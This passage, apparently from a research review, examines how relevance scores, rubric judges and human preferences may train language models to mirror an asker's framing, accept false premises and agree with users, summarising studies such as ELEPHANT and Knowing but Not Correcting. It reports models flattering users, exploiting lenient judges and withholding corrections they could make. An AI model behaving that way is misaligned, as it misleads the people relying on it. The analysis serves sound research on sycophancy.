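The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of mistake. In 32.9%, the criterion required two things and the judge accepted one, which is how a restated question could earn credit in the pH example. In another 21.1%, the judge checked only whether the reply was on topic, not whether it made the required claim. A judge that makes this second mistake in effect rewards relevance alone, and repeating the question's words is an easy way to seem relevant. The stronger judge made about a seventh as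 many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions. The researchers did not report how many of the wrongly credited replies restated the question.

A rubric can mislead even when the judge applies it correctly. For the model trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues compared replies from before and after training. Judging by the rubric, the three capable models preferred the trained model's reply on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubric, they preferred the original model's reply on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

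The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded replies for including something, and less than 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. The trained model met more of the inclusion criteria and wrote longer replies with more claims, including more false ones. The evidence for this explanation is correlational, and the researchers ran each training setup only once. Still, the fall in relevance shows that training on a detailed checklist of on-topic content can make answers less relevant overall.

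## Mirroring the asker's wording and framing

A reply can repeat a question's words while rejecting its premise, as Reply C did with the Einstein question. A reply can also adopt the question's framing and still reject the premise.

### What counts as framing

The *framing* of a question is the way it presents a situation: what the problem is, who is responsible for it and what would solve it. Suppose someone's sister keeps asking about their job search. They could ask a chatbot for advice in two ways:

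- "My sister keeps asking about my job search. How do I get her to stop interfering?"
- "My sister keeps asking about my job search. How can I let her help without getting stressed?"

Both versions share a topic and a factual premise, that the sister keeps asking, which would be false if she had asked only once. Their framing differs, because one treats the sister as the problem and the other treats her as a source of help. Tone is separate from framing, since the person could write either version politely or angrily.

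Here are two possible replies to the version about interfering:

- "Tell her the subject is off limits, and walk away if she brings it up."
- "Asking about your job search isn't necessarily interfering. She may be worried about you, so find out why she keeps asking before you tell her to stop."

Both replies are on topic. The first, which advises walking away, accepts the question's framing but shares hardly any words with it. The second, which advises finding out why she asks, rejects the framing but repeats "job search", "keeps asking", "interfering" and "stop". A score that counted shared words would therefore be higher for the second reply, even though it rejects the framing.

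Accepting a framing is often reasonable. If the sister phones six times a day, "interfering" may be a fair description.

### How ELEPHANT measures framing

The best-known measurements come from *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which tests how far chatbots protect a user's self-image. It covers 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, up from eight in an earlier version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025).

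The researchers gave the models 3,027 requests for personal advice that people had already answered. GPT-4o then labelled every reply, human or not, on three yes-or-no measures:

- *Validation* means showing an understanding of the user's feelings, for example by calling them normal.
- *Indirectness* means making suggestions ("you might want to try") instead of telling the user what to do.
- *Framing* means working within the user's assumptions and goals without challenging any of them.

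Under the framing measure, a reply counts as a challenge if any part of it questions the user's beliefs, goals or emotional focus, so the measure also captures premise acceptance. In one example from GPT-4o's instructions, a person asks what to do in a falling lift. An answer that such accidents are extremely unlikely counts as a challenge, although it doesn't tell the person what to do. GPT-4o's framing labels matched the majority view of three human annotators in 85% of test cases.

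| Replies to advice requests | Validation | Indirectness | Framing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 21% | 60% |
| Average of 11 models | 72% | 84% | 88% |

Every model accepted the framing more often than people did, from 76% for Gemini to 96% for one of the Mistral models. But people also accepted it in most of their replies, so the gap of 28 percentage points between models and people is more informative than the models' overall rate of 88%. Whether the models accepted the framing was almost unrelated to how warm their replies were, with a correlation of 0.00 between accepting the framing and validation.

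A high rate could mean that the models judged most of these askers to be right. To test this, Cheng and colleagues used 1,591 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had sided with the poster in every case. GPT-4o rewrote each story from the other person's point of view, and the models answered both versions.

On average, the models accepted the framing of both sides in 76% of the conflicts. The detailed results imply acceptance rates of 92% for the original poster's framing and 81% for the other person's. The forum's verdict therefore changed the rate by only about 11 percentage points, and the models mostly accepted whichever account they were given. The rewritten stories may have been less natural than the originals, but this is the clearest evidence that models take their framing from the asker.

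### What raters preferred

A simple explanation would be that people like replies that share their framing, and training on their choices makes models accept the asker's framing more. If so, the replies raters prefer should accept the framing more often than those they reject.

Cheng and colleagues checked this with 1,404 personal-advice queries from three collections of rated replies. They also sampled 10,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset for training models to be helpful and harmless. Each cell in the table gives the rate for preferred replies, then the rate for dispreferred ones.

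| Data | Validation | Indirectness | Framing accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice queries | 38% / 33% | 58% / 54% | 18% / 19% |
| HH-RLHF, all | 5% / 4% | 47% / 41% | 55% / 55% |
| HH-RLHF, helpful half | 4% / 4% | 45% / 51% | 79% / 60% |
| HH-RLHF, harmless half | 6% / 4% | 49% / 31% | 31% / 49% |

On the advice queries, raters tended to prefer validating and indirect replies, but there was no significant difference for framing. This counts against the simple explanation, because a reward model trained on these choices probably wouldn't learn to give higher rewards to replies that accept the asker's framing. Under the reweighting formula, a behaviour that doesn't vary with reward doesn't become more common. With 1,404 pairs, the standard error of the framing difference is about 1.5 points, so the comparison could have missed a preference of one or two points but probably not a large one.

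One limit of the result is that both framing rates for the advice queries are far below the 88% the models reached on the benchmark, which suggests that the queries or replies were of a different kind.

In the helpful half of the HH-RLHF data, preferred replies accepted the user's framing 19 points more often than dispreferred ones. In the harmless half, they accepted it 18 points less often, probably because many preferred replies were refusals. The two differences cancel out in the combined figures. Raters may therefore reward accepted framing when they judge helpfulness, perhaps because a helpful reply usually pursues the goal the user set. But the comparison can't separate a preference for the user's framing from a preference for replies that do what the user asked.

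Preference training can also change framing when it targets something else. Cheng and colleagues trained copies of a small Llama model on pairs of replies, preferring the reply that matched what people had done on a single measure. Training on framing made little difference. On new advice requests, the model accepted the asker's framing 32 points more often than people did, compared with 30 points for the original model on the full set. Training on indirectness reduced the gap to 18 points.

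Testing models before and after each stage of training would show more directly when they learn to accept the asker's framing. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) does this for three series of models, but only 15–48% of its base models' replies were both coherent and responsive to the user's situation.

### When accepting the framing is correct

ELEPHANT's framing measure records whether a reply goes along with the user but doesn't account for whether it should. In *FIGS*, Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They had GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model, answer each of 50 ELEPHANT prompts in six styles. Five styles required it to reach a reference conclusion that the evidence in the prompt supported, and the sixth required it to agree with the user whatever the evidence.

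In one prompt, new parents asked whether they were wrong to refuse to let grandparents without flu shots hold their baby, while giving priority to relatives who had at least tried to get vaccinated. A reply that worked within their framing suggested explaining that only vaccinated adults could hold the baby and offering other ways to bond. The flattering reply called the user an incredible parent and the grandparents selfish.

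| Style of reply | Conclusion | Flagged for validation | Flagged for framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | Supported | 94% | 70% |
| Cold | Supported | 8% | 76% |
| Direct advice | Supported | 18% | 80% |
| Gentle suggestions | Supported | 52% | 84% |
| Working within the user's goal | Supported | 42% | 96% |
| Flattery | Agrees regardless | 100% | 96% |

The framing measure flagged the flattering replies no more often than the replies that worked sensibly within the user's goal, so penalising every flagged reply would penalise a lot of good advice.

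Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether avoiding the flags made replies worse. They told Luna to answer 200 prompts with commands, no sympathy and, wherever possible, a challenge to the user's premise. The framing rate fell to 19%, but 56.5% of the replies failed the researchers' own test of whether a reply responds properly to what the user has shared. For example, a user whose fiancée's father had just died described finding emails that pointed to an affair. Luna's reply consisted of commands about the emails and did not mention the death.

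ELEPHANT's best defence is that it compares models with people. Good advice that accepts the user's framing also raises the human rate, so flags on good replies do not by themselves explain a 28-point gap. The measure can also detect a real difference in framing. In another experiment, Luna wrote 50 pairs of replies with the same warm opening and the same reasoning but opposite conclusions. The framing measure flagged 88% of the replies that simply endorsed the user and 10% of the replies with a supported conclusion. Pulipaka and colleagues say they are not claiming that ELEPHANT's classifiers miss the features they target. Their results mean that a high framing rate is evidence of mirroring, but not by itself evidence of bad advice.

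### Engaging with a view without deferring to it

Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*. Psychologists use *conversational receptiveness* to mean language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view. A receptive speaker might acknowledge the other person's perspective, point out areas of agreement and hedge their own claims, yet still disagree. *Deference* means changing one's judgement to suit the other person.

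The researchers took Reddit comments telling posters they were in the wrong and had a language model rewrite them to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, but the rewrites got clearly higher sycophancy scores on a scale that added ELEPHANT's three measures to a measure of positivity.

Next, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites that still told the asker they were in the wrong. Participants rated the rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale. These rewrites were only about six words longer on average, so length can't explain much of the difference. For model-written replies, the gain was just 0.13 points, probably because the originals were already fairly receptive. Participants who thought the asker was in the wrong also preferred the rewritten human comments, by 1.66 points, so sympathy with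 the asker doesn't explain the preference.

In ELEPHANT's defence, these results add four measures together, so they don't show how much the framing measure contributed. Some overlap is inevitable because validation and positivity are themselves signs of receptiveness. A rewrite can also keep the same verdict but adopt more of the asker's account of what happened, and a higher framing score would then be correct.

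Isley and colleagues measured deference separately. They gave a model the same conflict twice, once in the user's own words and once as a neutral account about a third person, and compared how much it blamed the user each time. A score of 0.5 means the user's version made no difference on balance, and a higher score means the model tended to blame the user less when given that version.

| Model and method | Deference before | Deference after |
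|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, told to be more receptive | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, told to be more receptive | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, answers first and then rewrites | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, answers first and then rewrites | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Asking for a more receptive style also changed the judgements. Claude's score of 0.56 means that, after hearing the user's side, it became more lenient more often than it became harsher, by 12 percentage points. When the models settled on an answer first and then rewrote it to be more receptive, their style changed by 1.4 to 2.1 standard deviations but their judgements hardly changed.

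This shows that pressure to change a model's manner can also change its opinions, but that this side effect is avoidable. The researchers applied the pressure through instructions, so a training reward might have a different effect.

### How the wording of a question changes the reply

If models mirror framing, rephrasing a question should change their answers most when it changes what the question implies. In *Sweet Talkers*, Choi, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this with 300 relationship problems, such as jealousy that persists despite a partner's reassurance. They wrote each problem as a statement, a conditional, a question and a command. They also wrote a version of each that presupposed the user was right, for a total of 2,400 prompts. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash answered each prompt and then a follow-up such as "Are you sure?"

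Grammatical form did not systematically affect ELEPHANT's measures. Presupposing that the user was right had a stronger effect, and the gap between the two kinds of prompt widened after the follow-up. Both models also accepted the user's framing more often in their second replies.

The framing results depend on a fairly unreliable judge. The researchers tested three language models as judges against human annotators. Gemini 3 Flash did best on the other measures, but it flagged first replies to questions for framing 46 to 50 percentage points more often than people did, so they used Claude 3 Haiku for framing. Haiku came within 22 points of the human rates on first replies but differed by up to 58 points on second replies. Most of the large errors on second replies were undercounts, so they probably don't explain the rise after the follow-up. But they make the gap between the two kinds of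 prompt uncertain, because for GPT-5 Mini the judge missed much more framing with prompts that presupposed the user was right.

Cheng and colleagues tried changing "I" to "someone" so that the model would have no user to please. On advice requests, this reduced the framing gap between models and people only from 28 points to 25. On Reddit posts where forum users had judged the poster to be at fault, the gap grew from 34 points to 44. A third-person question can still carry the asker's framing, because it includes only what the asker chose to describe.

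Telling the model to challenge the user's premise "when it is appropriate to do so" had a much larger effect, but the model often challenged the wrong premises. GPT-4o's acceptance of the framing fell to about 2% on ordinary requests for advice, far below the human rate of 60%, but rose to about 98% on a separate set of statements chosen for their doubtful assumptions, such as "I think my partner doesn't care about me". In similar tests for the 2025 version, Cheng and colleagues found that models often challenged a framing superficially, without the useful reconsideration that people offered.

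### Why people might reward mirroring

Repeating someone's words can show that you have listened. In *Mimicry for Money* (2003), van Baaren, Holland and colleagues reported that a waitress received larger tips when she repeated customers' orders word for word. But repeating an order also usefully confirms that it is right, and a customer leaving a tip is not judging the quality of an answer. The experiment makes it plausible, but does not show, that people would reward a chatbot for using their words.

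Isley and colleagues asked people to compare two written replies, which is closer to how developers train chatbots. The ratings suggest that people reward signs of engagement even from someone who disagrees with them. A reward model could learn this preference and favour replies that begin by acknowledging the asker's view. But the rewrites changed several features at once, so the experiment can't show whether people valued seeing their own words or framing repeated in particular.

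### Would a relevance score reward accepted framing?

Whether rewarding on-topic answers teaches a model to accept the asker's framing probably depends on how the answers are scored. As the example of the sister shows, a score based on shared words isn't consistently higher for replies that accept the framing.

Scores based on recovering the question from the reply are more likely to favour a reply that accepts the question's framing than one that challenges it, for the same reason that they probably favour the false answer about Einstein. If a reply suggests that the sister may be worried, a model might recover "Why does my sister keep asking about my job search?" instead of a question about how to make her stop. A language model judge could have the same bias if its instructions are to reward replies that address the question directly. It might then mark down the answer that lifts rarely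 fall, which ELEPHANT counts as a challenge.

These are inferences from how the scores work, because none of these studies trained a model on a relevance score and then measured whether it mirrored the asker's framing. The nearest evidence comes from the helpful half of HH-RLHF, where raters judged overall helpfulness rather than relevance alone. Researchers could test the link by giving the two sides of each Reddit conflict to models trained with and without a relevance reward.

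## Accepting what the question takes for granted

Some questions assume something false. For example, "Why did Einstein fail mathematics at school?" assumes that he failed, which he did not. Any reply that gives a reason for the failure makes the same assumption, so a relevance score that favours direct answers might favour replies that accept false premises.

### What a question presupposes

Linguists call what a sentence takes for granted its *presupposition*. Negating the sentence or turning it into a question usually leaves the presupposition in place. "Sam regrets voting for Nader" and "Sam does not regret voting for Nader" both take for granted that Sam voted for Nader, and so does "Does Sam regret voting for Nader?" Answering "yes" or "no" to that question accepts that Sam voted for Nader. Someone who knows that Sam didn't vote has to challenge the question instead.

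Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, explains presupposition through what people in a conversation treat as shared background. A proposition is *common ground* when everyone accepts it for the purpose of the conversation, everyone believes that everyone accepts it, and so on. Someone can accept a proposition in this sense without believing it. Stalnaker imagines Alice asking Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?" Bob could correct her by saying "it's a girl", or correct her and answer the question at once by saying "She is ten months old". If Alice mentions "the man drinking a martini" and Bob knows that the man's glass contains Perrier, he may let the harmless mistake pass because he can tell whom she means.

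Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, named this process *accommodation*. If a remark needs a presupposition that is missing, the presupposition "springs into existence" as long as nobody objects. The background of a conversation tends to change so that what people say becomes acceptable, whereas a baseball batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of the required four has simply played incorrectly. Someone who offers a reason for Einstein's failure therefore helps to make the failure common ground, whatever they privately believe.

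Accommodation usually makes conversation easier. If a colleague says she has to pick up her sister at the airport, nobody asks her to prove that she has a sister. Language models learn from human writing, so they could have learned to accommodate before any reward training. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses accommodation to help explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs.

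### The direct-answer argument

The worry about relevance scores can be set out as an argument:

1. A relevance score rewards direct answers.
2. A direct answer accepts the question's presuppositions.
3. Therefore, when a presupposition is false, the score rewards accepting it.

The first premise is true of some scores. Ragas describes a relevant answer as one that "directly and appropriately addresses the original question", and its method of recovering the question probably scores the false answer about Einstein higher than the correction. But Microsoft's instructions include accuracy in relevance. Scores based on shared words do not measure directness, and a single word can determine whether they rank the false answer above or below the correction.

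The second premise holds for the Einstein question, because the whole question depends on the mistake and there is no true reason to give. It fails when the mistake is incidental, as with "She is ten months old," because a model can correct the mistake and still answer directly. In some examples from *FPCO-Dialog* (2026), a test of models that answer questions about images, a model pointed out that the animal in the picture was a dog, not a cat, then answered the main question. In others, it answered without mentioning that the question had put an object in the wrong place.

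Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires that corrections score lower than direct answers. If both scored equally, training on the score would not favour accepting the question's false premise. The main objection to the argument is that a good correction is also relevant.

### Why a correction can be relevant

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, gave speakers the maxim "Be relevant", but admitted that it hid difficult problems, including what kinds of relevance there are. He also thought that truthfulness mattered more than some other maxims, and allowed that the others might apply only once a speaker is being truthful. If so, it makes little sense to praise Reply B ("Einstein failed mathematics at school because the lessons bored him") for its relevance while ignoring that it is false.

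Roberts (2012), in *Information structure in discourse*, defines relevance more exactly. She treats a question as a set of possible answers. A statement is relevant if it at least partly answers the *question under discussion*, which means it confirms or rules out at least one of those answers. Suppose someone asks whom Mary invited, and the only candidates are Alice and Grace. "Mary didn't invite Grace" is a partial answer, while "Mary invited nobody" is a complete one because it settles whether she invited each of them.

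The possible answers to the Einstein question would include "He failed because the lessons bored him" and "He failed because he was ill". If he did not fail, all the possible answers are false. Reply C ("Einstein did not fail mathematics at school; he excelled at it") is then a complete answer, like "Mary invited nobody".

This reasoning depends on treating a statement with a false presupposition as false. Some theorists hold that it is neither true nor false, in which case Reply C does not answer the question. But Reply C still shows that the question has no answer. In Roberts's theory, people stop discussing a question once they find it unanswerable and return to any larger question it was meant to help answer.

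People often ask small questions to settle larger ones. In one of Roberts's examples, people wondering what seafood John will eat ask whether he is allergic to clams. If someone replies that John keeps kosher, they still don't know whether he is allergic, but they know he won't eat clams and can drop the question. Similarly, a pupil might ask why Einstein failed mathematics because she wonders whether bad marks rule out a career in science. Reply B answers the question she asked but misleads her about careers in science, whereas she learns from Reply C that Einstein's case is no evidence either way.

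The objection therefore succeeds under Roberts's definition of relevance. But a model in training learns from the score it receives, so what it learns depends on how the scorer's instructions or formula treat a correction.

### Two judges for the Einstein question

Suppose a developer can choose between two language model judges that score replies from 0 to 1. The first is told to reward replies for answering the question as directly as possible and to ignore accuracy. The second is told to reward replies that tell the asker what they need to know, including any mistake the question contains. The table uses invented scores to show how the two judges might differ.

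| Reply | Direct-answer judge | Asker's-needs judge |
|---|---|---|
| A (copy) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| B (false answer) | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| C (correction in the question's words) | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| D (correction in other words) | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The first judge scores Reply B 0.6 higher than Reply C. Training at a pressure of 10 would multiply B's odds relative to C by e⁶, or about 403, under the reweighting formula. A model that gave C 95% of the time and B 5% of the time before training would give B more than 95% of the time afterward. With the second judge, the model would almost never give B.

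However, the second judge would also prefer Reply B if it treated the myth as true, so it needs the information that Einstein did well at mathematics. One solution is to supply it. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) includes instructions for a judge that receives the question, its false presupposition and the correct information. The judge gives 1 to a reply that challenges the presupposition and 0 to one that accepts it, so Replies C and D would get 1 and Reply B would get 0. This works for a test set in which researchers have already identified every false premise, but developers do not have that information for ordinary questions.

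### Whether real graders mark corrections down

The scores in the table are based on the assumption that a judge told to reward directness would give corrections low marks. None of the false-premise benchmarks discussed below measured how a relevance grader scores corrections, so this assumption is supported by reasoning rather than data.

The nearest evidence is an experiment on human preferences in *Fool Me, Fool Me* (2024), in which 80 people compared false replies with true but uninformative ones. They preferred the false reply in 273 of 400 comparisons (68%). Those who chose the true reply were better at judging whether statements from their preferred reply were true, which suggests that some of the others had not noticed the falsehood. A grader who doesn't know the facts might likewise prefer a confident explanation of Einstein's failure to a vague denial that he failed. But the experiment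 did not compare falsehoods with informative truths, such as a good correction.

In the helpful half of HH-RLHF, raters also tended to prefer responses that accepted the question's framing, but the analysis that found this did not separate false premises from true ones.

### How often models accept false premises

For *CREPE* (2022), Yu, Min and colleagues collected questions from online forums and found that 25% contained a false presupposition. The systems they tested were moderately good at finding presuppositions but struggled to tell which presuppositions were true. *Won't Get Fooled Again* (2023) introduced FalseQA, a dataset with questions such as "How many eyes does the sun have?" It has 4,730 questions, half of them with false premises, according to *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge* (2023).

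Later benchmarks vary how a question expresses the false belief. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) turned each of about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge into five prompts: a neutral question, a tentative suggestion that the claim was true, a question that clearly presupposed it, a request for a report supporting it, and a demand for such a report with citations. When the claim was false, a reply counted as accurate only if it disagreed with the claim.

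Across the five kinds of prompt, models that reasoned before answering failed to challenge 26% to 42% of false claims. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best. When the prompt demanded a report, the failure rate rose to between 37% and 70%. Turning on reasoning raised each model's accuracy on false claims by about 2 to 13 percentage points, but models still agreed more as the presupposition became stronger.

The averages don't clearly show how often models accept a question's premise, because they include neutral questions, which presuppose nothing, and requests for one-sided writing, which differ from ordinary questions. The researchers tested the models in December 2025, so current models may do better.

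*Cancer-Myth* (2025) presents 585 patient questions, each containing a common misconception about cancer among complicated personal details. A system in which several language models played doctors and combined their answers corrected only 2.2% of the misconceptions. The questions were designed to be difficult, so this is not an estimate of how the system would handle typical patients.

### Ignorance or accommodation

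A model may accept a false premise because it doesn't know the premise is false. If it says Einstein failed mathematics when asked directly, Reply B reflects ignorance. If it says he did not fail but still gives Reply B to the "why" question, it has accommodated the premise. Rewarding direct answers could teach a model to accommodate without changing what it knows, so researchers need to test for both ignorance and accommodation.

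Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested language models on the policies of four German political parties. For each policy, they asked a model directly whether the party supported it and whether the party opposed it, three times each. They then asked *loaded questions*, which presupposed the opposite of the truth. In one, they asked whether voters resented the fact that the far-right AfD did not favour permanent border controls between EU countries. The AfD does favour them, but a Llama model replied that many voters had been angry.

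GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41.4% of its replies, rejected it in 38.1% and gave an unclear answer in the rest. When it had answered at most one of the six direct questions correctly, it accepted the premise on all three attempts in 85.4% of cases. When it had answered all six correctly, it rejected the premise on all three attempts in 52.7% of cases. Missing knowledge therefore explains many of the failures, but GPT-4o also failed to reject some premises consistently after answering all six questions correctly.

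It also answered 89.5% of the direct questions correctly when the right answer was "yes", but only 63.6% when it was "no". The researchers compare this to people's tendency to avoid contradicting each other. A general bias against answering "no" could therefore explain why the model accepted some of the premises, even without any reward for relevance.

*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested the effect of wording more directly. It paired each of 25 facts with a falsehood and put that falsehood into a prompt in five different wordings. Minerva-7B gave 18 wrong answers when the prompt presupposed the falsehood and between one and four under each of the other wordings. The facts were the same under every wording, so ignorance cannot explain the difference. The result comes from a single small model, so it shows that the effect can be large but not that it is typical.

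Newer models usually correct an obvious falsehood when it appears alone. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight models 300 false claims, first alone and then inside a routine task. The task prompt described some background, specified the output and discouraged unsolicited comments. The last column of the table gives the share of claims that a model corrected when they appeared alone but accepted inside the task.

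| Model | Corrected alone | Corrected inside a task | Corrections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 15.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 17.3% | 81.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 97.0% | 52.3% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% | 19.3% |

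Models corrected claims less often inside a task partly because they were following instructions, since the prompt discouraged the kind of comment that a correction would be. The researchers could also try up to ten versions of the task for each claim, and the median number needed before a model complied was between one and four. The table may therefore overstate how often a single request would suppress a correction. The result still matters for training because some relevance judges give extra credit for leaving out "extraneous information". If a judge treated corrections as extraneous, training on its scores might have a similar effect to this instruction.

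Chen and colleagues also looked for signs that the models still detected the errors. They calculated the average difference in Qwen3.5 9B's internal activity between when it corrected a claim and when it complied. Adding this difference to the model's activity during a task raised its correction rate from 0% to 58.2%. The intervention supplied no facts about the individual claims, so the model must already have contained the information needed to correct many of them.

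Counting corrections can also make models look better than they are, because a judge that only checks whether a reply contains a correction would give it full marks even if it affirmed the falsehood too. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5, on requests for reading material about a false statement, which the user stated openly instead of presupposing. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies, usually less often than when someone asked directly whether the statement was true. But 29.4% of replies mixed pushback with affirmation, often with the affirmation first. A study with 300 people suggested that such mixed replies may fail to correct a reader's mistake.

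None of these experiments compared models trained with and without a relevance reward. They show that models accept premises they could have corrected, but the cause could be imitation of human conversation, training to follow instructions, or a reward for direct answers.

### When models correct too much

In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) tested several methods that make a model look for false premises before it answers. The methods that caught more false premises also tended to reject more true ones.

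The cause was poor fact-checking. When Gemini 3 Flash checked presuppositions from questions about cancer, it correctly rejected 93% to 98% of the false ones but accepted only 13% to 33% of the true ones, depending on how much evidence it had and whether it reasoned first. It did better on questions built from a database of general facts. With web search, it rejected 94% of the false presuppositions there and accepted 76% of the true ones.

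Unnecessary corrections are costly because most questions have true premises. Wang and colleagues examined 100 real questions to chatbots and found false presuppositions in about 13%. A sample of that size has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. They scored replies from 1 to 5 on how well they handled the premise, and calculated an overall score:

$$V = 0.13\,V_F + 0.87\,V_T$$

V_F is the average score on questions with false presuppositions, and V_T is the average on questions with true ones. Raising V_F from 1 to 5, the largest possible improvement, would add 0.52 to the overall score, but a fall of just 0.6 points in V_T would cancel that gain. Simply asking the model to answer the question earned the highest overall score, even though a model prompted this way rarely rejected a false premise.

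The calculation gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake. In medicine, accepting a dangerous myth may do far more harm than questioning a sound belief, and Wang and colleagues expect false presuppositions to be more common in medicine. But their results count against rewarding every correction. A model rewarded this way and trained only on questions with false premises would probably learn to object to sound questions too.

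## Agreement with the asker and where it is learned

People often state a view openly instead of building it into a question. Someone might write, "I think Einstein failed mathematics at school. Am I right?" A model that says yes endorses a false belief. Models could learn to agree in two ways. Scores for staying on topic may reward replies that are close to the prompt, and agreeing may be one way to stay close. Or people may prefer replies that agree with them, and models may learn to agree from people's choices.

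### What each explanation predicts

The two explanations differ on replies that repeat the asker's words but contradict the asker. The table shows how many words each reply repeats from the seven-word statement "I think Einstein failed mathematics at school".

| Reply | Words repeated | Agrees? | Gains if closeness pays? | Gains if agreement pays? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, Einstein failed mathematics at school." | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
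| "You're right, he did." | 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
| "No, Einstein never failed mathematics at school." | 5 | No | Yes | No |
| "No, his marks were excellent." | 0 | No | No | No |

If a user says that Einstein failed mathematics at school, a reward for closeness to the prompt should favor "No, Einstein never failed mathematics at school" over "You're right, he did," while a reward for agreement should favor the second reply.

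Some relevance judges reward direct answers instead of shared words, but this does little to support the first explanation, because "no" answers "Am I right?" as directly as "yes" does. The likely bias towards accepting false premises in "why" questions therefore need not extend to views the asker states openly. Embeddings often give little weight to words like "not", so "Einstein failed" and "Einstein never failed" would tend to get similar scores, and rewarding similarity would favour neither reply.

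None of the studies below compared all four kinds of reply. They examined how strongly people and reward models favour agreement, and how much models agree before any training with rewards.

### Agreement in people's choices

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that all five chatbots they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, tended to adjust their answers to suit the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer and added that they were "really not sure", accuracy fell by up to 27%.

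Another of their tests is closer to echoing. The researchers chose 15 famous poems that every chatbot could attribute to the right poet, then wrote 300 requests to analyze them, each naming the wrong poet. The chatbots often repeated the mistake. In one example, the user credited John Donne's "Song" to Sylvia Plath, and so did the chatbot. A program counted a reply as repeating the mistake if it contained the wrong attribution and not the right one.

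The user never asked who wrote the poem, so this test measures whether the model accepts a false premise more than whether it agrees with an opinion. It also gives little evidence that closeness to the prompt is the cause, because a correction such as "This is by Donne, not Plath" repeats the user's wording as much as an analysis that leaves the error uncorrected.

To find out what people reward, the researchers used 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpful half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic the replies were. A regression then predicted which reply people had preferred:

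$$P(\text{people prefer A to B}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i}}$$

Here φ_i is 1 if reply A has more of feature i, −1 if reply B does, and 0 if they don't differ. The weight α_i is the effect of that feature when the others stay the same. The regression correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out from training, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

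Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the best. People also favoured truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, but training can magnify a small preference. If agreement raised that chance from 50% to 56%, it would add about 0.24 to the reply's reward under the Bradley–Terry model. At a pressure of 10, this would multiply the odds of agreement by about 11.

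A regression like this could separate the effect of relevance from that of agreement. In their main discussion, however, Sharma and colleagues compare agreement with truthfulness and draw no conclusion about relevance.

The researchers also studied the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, both the poem mistakes and agreement with wrong answers decreased. Both decreased further when the researchers added a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model scored. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the poem mistakes increased, as did the tendency to praise work that the user liked. The two experiments started from different models and used different prompts, so we can't tell from them why the results differed.

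In a final test, the user stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user higher than a bare correction 95% of the time. This figure overstates the preference for agreement, because the agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts and the correction offered no explanation. When the correction explained the mistake, it usually scored higher, but the agreeing reply still scored higher for 45% of the hardest misconceptions.

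### Rewards for agreement and for correction

Shapira and colleagues more systematically compared the rewards for agreeing with the user and for correcting them. In one of their prompts, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, guesses that it can, and says they are unsure. For each prompt, the researchers instructed a model to write 64 replies supporting the user's view and 64 correcting it. Three public reward models, all trained on human choices, then scored the replies.

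The three reward models gave agreeing replies a higher average score than correcting ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. On those prompts, training with them would push a model towards the user's mistake. The share was similar for all three, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

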